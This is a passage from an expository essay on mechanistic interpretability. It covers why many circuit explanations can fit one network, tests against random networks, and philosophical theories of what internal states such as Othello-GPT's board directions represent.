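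Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a program could find such maps in practice. In one task, a network received two pairs of short number lists. It had to answer yes if the lists matched in both pairs or in neither, and no if they matched in only one. With a linear map, the algorithm that checks both pairs fitted the early layers much better than the third. With a flexible non-linear map, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so where the computation appeared to happen depended on the choice of map. Flexible maps also reached more than 80% interchange accuracy on networks with random weights.

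The other main task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues aligned it with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million weights. The two smallest models never learned the task, but flexible maps could align the algorithm with them. For models with random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size. The score depends only on the outputs after a swap, so φ⁻¹ can presumably set the activity to a state from which the later layers produce the right name.

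These maps worked on held-out test examples, so the usual check for overfitting would not have ruled them out. But an algorithm that first copies one of the four lists stayed near 50% accuracy with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for it. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that a program can find it from limited data.

Researchers therefore face a trade-off like the one with probes. A linear map can miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, while a more flexible map can find variables that the network never computes. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. Their results do give some support to linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the linear alignment improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, whereas the most flexible map was nearly perfect from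 the start.

### Is one useful explanation enough?

One reply is that an explanation only has to help people predict or control a network, so it doesn't matter if others fit equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which, according to Méloux and colleagues, posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

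This is a good reply when the rival explanations have the same implications for everything people want to do with them. But someone who wants to change the XOR circuit's output by editing the left neuron would do opposite things depending on which of the two readings they followed. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that success on one set of tests supports a prediction about new conditions only if the tests have ruled out explanations that would fail under those conditions. They add that different uses need different degrees of uniqueness. Finding the right group of dimensions may be enough to steer a model towards a concept, but editing a piece of knowledge requires finding the individual dimensions.

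### Interventions on single components

Another reply is to set stricter criteria for explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for every part of the network, and that researchers who leave out a component should show that it has no effect. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because researchers would then reject an entirely different explanation merely for using one more neuron.

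*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where interventions on single components do leave one explanation. A network copies an input bit X into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1, so the output always equals X. A circuit with A alone, B alone or both gives the right answers. The two single-neuron circuits tie for smallest, and because A and B have identical roles, no preference that treats them equally can break the tie.

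If we set A to 1 by hand while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit with A alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts every result.

In this example we know in advance which neurons to set. In a large network, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows which interventions would reveal them all. Extra interventions can rule out explanations that had fit exactly, but they may still leave more than one, as in the XOR network, where 159 placements passed every swap.

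The usual score also tests less than the definition of causal abstraction requires. Suppose the network is the parity switch and the proposed algorithm is the counter. Replacing the switch's bit with the bit from another string always has the same effect on the answer as replacing the counter's total with the total from that string, so the counter gets a perfect score. The full definition would rule out the counter, because it also requires the network's state to determine the algorithm's state, and the switch's bit does not determine the total.

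### Tests against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate, so it needs a measure of uncertainty and a test against networks that lack the supposed mechanism. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because they had made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

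The simplest test applies the same method to copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + the number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper reports this test for probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Another experiment probed a small Pythia model for the coordinates of places. The input token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and they still explained about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The last layers of the trained model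 did clearly better. Most of the apparent map was therefore already in the token vectors, but the trained layers added to it.

Such a test would also expose the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues, which fit random language models as well as trained ones. It would help less with the XOR readings. A trained network computes XOR and few random networks do, so the trained network could easily pass the test and still have thousands of readings. In such cases, the paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, instead of whichever one the search returned.

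### When are two interpretations equivalent?

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two models share an interpretation instead of asking which interpretation is right. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets researchers compare two models without specifying the algorithm either one implements.

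Their method creates variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then tests whether a linear map relates each variant's activity more closely to that of its own original or to that of the other model. The score is 1 if variants are closer to each model equally often, and 0 if they are always closer to their own original.

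To check the method, Sun and Toneva hard-coded six algorithms into transformers. Each algorithm decided whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list, and two counted to find duplicates. Variants of the same algorithm scored high when compared with each other. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and a sorting algorithm paired with a counting one scored 0.01. On the task of completing sentences with a name, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families. By this measure, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was equivalent to one with 160 million, so interpreting the smaller one might be enough.

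The original problem remains, because the method requires choosing a circuit before changing the components outside it. If many circuits fit, the set of variants depends on which one is chosen. The method would probably also give a low score to two pizza networks for modular addition that share no frequencies, even though they follow the same steps. Sun and Toneva themselves define equivalence relative to a chosen level of detail and a chosen class of alignment maps.

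### Stating the assumptions

If uniqueness always depends on assumptions, researchers can at least state them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, recommend a practice from econometrics. They say a paper should state whether its claim is causal and how the evidence is supposed to establish it. It should also list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed.

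Lin and Liu's main example is a well-known circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 for completing sentences with the right name. The claim assumed that the circuit contained every relevant pathway and that the interventions did not activate other pathways that are normally dormant. According to Lin and Liu, the original paper did not state these assumptions. Makelov and colleagues later showed that an intervention can produce the expected change through a pathway the model does not normally use.

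Lin and Liu examined ten hand-selected papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions, although six papers discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in another 30 papers, but the coders worked only from abstracts and basic details such as titles, so this result is not evidence about the rest of those papers. In a separate pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. A common example is calling something "the" circuit when the experiments show only that it is a circuit that works.

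Disclosing assumptions doesn't reduce the number of explanations that fit, and Lin and Liu accept that it could turn into boilerplate. But it lets readers see what a claim of uniqueness depends on. Someone who reports a linear alignment, for example, would have to say that the result assumes linear storage.

### From toy networks to large models

The XOR counts probably exaggerate the problem for large models in one respect. When a network has only four inputs to get right, its neurons can differ in ways that never affect an answer. The number of explanations fell when the network had more to learn, and a language model has far more to learn. But it also has far more components, and wider networks had more explanations. Large models also have redundant pathways, so when researchers remove a component, others sometimes compensate.

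Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to large models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale must show why. That seems fair, but it doesn't justify extrapolating from networks with at most ten hidden neurons to a figure for a language model. Sutter and colleagues' experiments are closer to practice because they used real language models, though small ones by current standards. Their most striking results also came from flexible maps, whereas most studies use linear ones.

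In a tiny network, researchers can check what all the explanations have in common. In each of the 24 readings of the XOR circuit, one neuron in the first hidden layer is NAND and the other is NOR, though the readings differ on which is which. The claim that this layer computes NAND and NOR is therefore safer than any single reading. Nobody can list all the explanations of a large model, but researchers could run several independent searches and put more trust in the claims that the results share.

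## Would a complete account of the mechanism fix what its states represent?

Suppose researchers could rule out rival explanations and learn exactly what every weight in a network does. In Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves, they might study a direction whose activity is high when the player about to move owns the disc on square e4. They would know how each earlier move affects this activity and how later layers use it to predict legal moves. But their account would describe only how numbers affect other numbers, not squares or discs. Philosophers call what a state represents its content. To conclude that this direction's content is "the disc on e4 is mine", the researchers would have to add something to their account of the mechanism, and there may be more than one way to do that.

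### Three squares and six readings

Suppose a language has the names "c4", "d4" and "e4" for three squares in a row, and the predicate "is black". Let π be the function that sends c4 to d4, d4 to e4, and e4 back to c4. We can use π to reinterpret the language. Each name now refers to the square that π assigns to its old referent, so "c4" refers to d4, and "is black" applies to π(x) exactly when x is black.

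Under the new reading, "c4 is black" is true if d4 has the new property, and d4 has it exactly when c4 is black. So this sentence and every other, including "some square is black", are true of the same boards as before, although every name now refers to a different square.

Quine called such functions proxy functions, because they give each object a stand-in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from his student Donald Davidson, in which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. The sentence "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true. Hilary Putnam used permutations like π to argue that fixing the conditions under which every sentence is true doesn't fix what any word refers to.

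There are six ways to assign the three names to the three squares, and all six work if we can reinterpret everything else to match. If the language also contains "is next to", and that phrase must keep its meaning, only two assignments work, the original and the one that swaps c4 and e4. If "is to the left of" must keep its meaning, only the original works. Putnam thought that no such requirement could help, because it would just add words to our theory that we could also reinterpret. The usual reply is that a causal link between a name and a square would itself fix what the name refers to, whether or not anyone states a theory about the link.

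### When shared structure is informative

The mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts and not what those relations are. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about the world. For example, if we know only that some relation puts three things in order, we know only that there are three things, because for any three things a, b and c, the list of pairs (a, b), (b, c), (a, c) is such a relation.

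The same goes for the claim that a network's 64 board directions share the structure of an Othello board. If any list of pairs counts as a relation, then any 64 objects stand in some relations that have that structure. The claim becomes informative only when someone specifies which relations in the world have to match.

Researchers often specify the relations they compare. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes a study that compared language models' activity for words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" with the positions of those colours in a standard map of human colour perception. The study could have found no match, but it found a modest, statistically significant one. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) reports that word representations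 in larger and better language models are more like human brain responses, and concludes that Newman's objection does not apply. That seems right, since the researchers measured the relations in both the models and the brains.

A rich enough pattern can also rule out permutations. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, shuffled each network's ten output neurons, and tried to recover which digit each neuron stood for using only the similarities between the neurons' incoming weights. A program tried all 3,628,800 orders and chose the one that best matched the average pattern in five networks with known labels. It identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training. Without dropout it identified only 38%, where chance is 10%, although both kinds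 of network classified digits about equally well. With only two neurons it did no better than chance, because swapping them leaves their similarity unchanged.

The experiment with dropout networks shows that each neuron has a distinctive place in a pattern that recurs across networks. Lässig's conclusion that the relations alone determine what each neuron in these networks represents is too strong, because the program also needed the labels of the five reference networks. Someone who had the pattern but no labelled example could not tell that it concerned digits.

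Othello's structure doesn't distinguish a square from the one it lands on when the board is turned through 180 degrees. The starting position looks the same after the turn, and every legal game becomes another legal game. We could therefore read the token for f5 as c4, the direction for e4 as a direction for d5, and so on for the whole board. The mechanism would make just as much sense, and random games would have the same statistics. Unlike the permutation of names, this reading changes when a representation is true, since a player can own the disc on e4 without owning the one on d5. To exclude it, we have to look outside the network, at the program that generated the games and the square it recorded with each token.

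### What could tie the direction to e4?

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that most theories of content rely on information, use or both. On an information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. On a use principle, it represents what the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at. Probes test for information and interventions test for use. The information principle rules out the turned-board interpretation of the e4 direction, because activity along that direction correlates with discs on the square the program recorded as e4, not with discs on d5.

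However, if a state represents whatever it carries information about, it is hard to say when the state is mistaken. A network might work out whose turn it is by counting moves. After a player passes, the count is wrong, so the e4 direction is active when the disc belongs to the opponent. We could say that the direction represents "mine" and is sometimes mistaken, or that it represents "mine, or the opponent's after a pass" and is always right. The correlation supports the second reading at least as well. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

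Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use this problem to argue against the claim that converging models must represent one underlying reality. Even if two models' similarity matrices matched perfectly, we would not know whether a state in either one represents dogs, the light that dogs reflect, or dogs together with the horses that also activate it in poor light. They also suggest that Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance similarity shows that the disjunction problem matters in practice. That link is weaker, because the correction removes chance matches, and the correlation between a dog and the light it reflects is not due to chance.

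*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains Fodor's own solution, which is that some correlations depend on others. A painted mule can trigger someone's concept of a zebra only because zebras trigger it. In the imagined network, the direction is active for an opponent's disc after a pass only because the same mechanism makes it active for the player's own discs the rest of the time. Fodor's solution therefore favours interpreting the direction as representing "mine".

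On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its history. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because of how it contributed to success when the system was evolving or learning. Toads, for example, have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured these states because they helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives states functions in a similar way, because it keeps the weights that reduce error. They don't think it matters that training adjusts the weights in a chosen direction while mutation is random. If the e4 direction survived training because it helped to predict moves when it matched the player's own discs, then its activity after a pass is an error.

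A full description of the present mechanism leaves this history out. Davidson imagined lightning in a swamp accidentally creating a duplicate of a human being. On the classical teleosemantic view, this Swampman's states would have no content, even though its mechanism is the same as ours. The same would be true of a network whose randomly chosen weights happened to match Othello-GPT's. According to Landau and Keren, the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but holds that they would gain some as Swampman interacted with its surroundings and learned from the results. A network with fixed weights would not learn this way, so it is less clear how the accidental copy's states could gain content.

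For Williams, a structural resemblance counts as representation only if the system exploits it, so that the system's success depends on how close the resemblance is. In many models of how rats plan routes, for instance, the brain uses the connections between cells for neighbouring places to find a short path. Othello-GPT seems to meet this condition, because editing its internal board changes which moves it predicts. The condition is harder to apply to a language model's map of colours. Words for similar colours may occur in similar sentences, so the model's activity could match the colours only because it matches the patterns of words, and those patterns might be all it needs to predict text. Williams still takes seriously the possibility that such models represent the world.

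### Charity and natural properties

Davidson's approach starts from the whole system rather than one state. Under his principle of charity, an interpreter makes a speaker's behaviour as intelligible as possible, usually by attributing mostly true beliefs. If we read the e4 direction as "yours" but read the rest of the network as before, we attribute a false belief about e4 in almost every position, along with predictions that make no sense given that belief, so charity rules out this reading. Charity is less help in interpreting the network that miscounts after a pass. Davidson discusses a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". We can say that the speaker means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that the speaker means blue and is wrong. Davidson thought that nothing in the world settles which interpretation is right, provided that the interpreter sticks to one.

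Besides charity, David Lewis wanted an interpretation to give the speaker reasons for acting, treat assertions as sincere, and avoid needlessly complex meanings. He later added that some properties are more natural than others and that words tend to refer to the natural ones. The standard example of an unnatural property is "grue", which applies to green things up to some date and to blue things after it. All of a speaker's uses of "green" before that date fit both "green" and "grue", but green things resemble each other in a way that grue things do not. Lewis's proposal also answers Newman and Putnam, because it gives a reason to hold fixed a natural relation such as "to the left of" rather than an arbitrary list of pairs.

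For the e4 direction, naturalness excludes "mine until the year 2100 and yours after that", which fits every game so far. But it cannot be the only consideration. Described in terms of colour, "mine" is like "grue", since it applies to black discs when Black is about to move and to white discs when White is. Black and white may well be the more natural properties of a disc, yet the probes and edits show that the network's code follows "mine". Naturalness can therefore decide between contents that fit equally well, but it shouldn't override a clear difference in fit. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that many ordinary words may need grue-like definitions in terms of what is fundamental. If so, a strong preference for natural properties could give the wrong content for much of what a language model has learned.

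### Reading a model's beliefs and goals

Chalmers wants to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as belief or desire, towards something that can be true or false. A list of active concepts is not enough. In his example, a system with the concepts of killing and humans active might be representing an order to kill people or an order not to. The attitude also matters, because a system that predicts a war is very different from one whose goal is war. Chalmers therefore proposes thought logging, in which a program would record a system's most important attitudes over time. A log entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win.

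Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour, and Lewis's from all the physical facts about a person. Chalmers starts from a system's computation, including its weights, activity and history, and adds facts about its environment where they matter. He accepts that nobody yet has a complete theory of how these facts determine attitudes. One of his examples of partial success is Othello-GPT, where probes and edits together support attributing the proposition "there is a black tile on e4" to the model. But training a probe requires knowing the true state of the board, and it is not obvious how to extend the method to goals.

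Chalmers uses "attitude" broadly enough to cover a thermostat, which represents the current temperature and has a target. He can therefore set aside whether AI systems have minds, but this doesn't settle what their states are about. According to externalism, which he discusses, that depends partly on the environment. Putnam imagined a planet where a different substance looks and behaves like water. A person there could be internally just like someone on Earth and still mean something different by "water". If this is right, two identical networks in different environments could also represent different things. Chalmers suggests that a log of a system's attitudes could often record "narrow content", which depends only on internal states, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) takes externalism further and argues that we should explain what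 AI systems represent by external facts, not by the details of their programs.

Goldstein and Levinstein also draw on interpretability research to argue that language models meet the main conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. The models' internal states carry information, affect outputs, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. Goldstein and Levinstein answer the objection that a text-only model has no contact with cats by arguing that cats cause text about cats, which affects the model. They also note that an object need not cause its representation. For example, a barometer reading represents a coming storm, although a fall in air pressure causes both.

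This is a good case that language models represent something, but a weaker case for any particular content. A state can carry information about both a cat and the word "cat", affect the output, and result from training, whether it represents the animal or the word. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that several networks of properties can share a structure, so structure alone may not settle which one a state refers to. They leave open whether language models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require.

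Fiction also makes it harder to infer content from shared structure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* points out that the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" occupy similar positions in their languages' vector spaces, near the words for "serpent" and "monster", though dragons don't exist. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that a language model as a whole represents a class of "appropriate" texts, which its makers define when they filter the data and reward certain answers. He compares the model to a map of Lisbon, which still represents Lisbon even when someone tries to use it in Brussels. His account concerns what people can properly use the model to learn about, so it is compatible with a single direction inside the model representing a square.

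### An unknown fact or no fact?

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, applies Quine's and Davidson's problem to thought logging. If a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation attributes to it, and several incompatible interpretations are equally good, there is no unique log to recover. The abstract concludes that we must either give up this view of attitudes or justify stricter constraints on interpretation. Chalmers has some room to give up the view, because he also draws on theories in which information and causal links help fix content.

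Some indeterminacy would be harmless anyway. Davidson compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. The same temperature is 20 degrees in Celsius and 68 in Fahrenheit. Neither scale is the true one, but that is no reason to doubt that temperature is real. Anyone can convert between the scales, and mistakes arise only from mixing them. Similarly, a log written in the terms of the three-square permutation would be true of exactly the same boards as an ordinary log, so no one who read it in those terms would be misled.

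The comparison fails when rival logs differ on whether a system is right or what it is trying to do. A chess program that wants to win and believes that moving the queen will win makes the same move as one that wants to lose and believes that the move will lose. The difference would matter a great deal for safety, and internal evidence helps to distinguish the two. If the state we call a belief is usually active when the move wins, the second interpretation makes the program's beliefs systematically false, so both the information the state carries and the principle of charity count against it. Lewis thought that mild indeterminacy would remain, but doubted that radically different sets of beliefs and desires could ever satisfy all his constraints perfectly.

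There could be a fact about what a state represents even though the mechanism doesn't fix it. If theories that appeal to causes or history are right, the turned Othello board, Swampman and the substance that resembles water show that identical mechanisms could have different contents. In those cases, content is underdetermined by the network's weights, because the facts that settle it are outside the network and someone who examined only the weights wouldn't know them. To show that content is indeterminate, meaning that no fact settles it, one would have to show that rival contents remain equally good even given the state's causes, history, use and surroundings. The permutation argument shows this only if nothing entitles us to hold any relation between words and things fixed. Even then, Davidson, unlike Quine, denied that there would be no facts about meaning.

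In some cases, there may be no fact about which of two very similar contents a state represents. Othello-GPT was trained on random games generated by a program, so there was never a physical disc on e4. The model's direction for e4 could represent an entry in the program's memory or a square in the abstract game. Knowing more about the network or the program might not settle which, and theories of content may not be precise enough to settle it either. But the two contents are true in the same positions and lead to the same predictions, so the choice seems to matter no more than choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.
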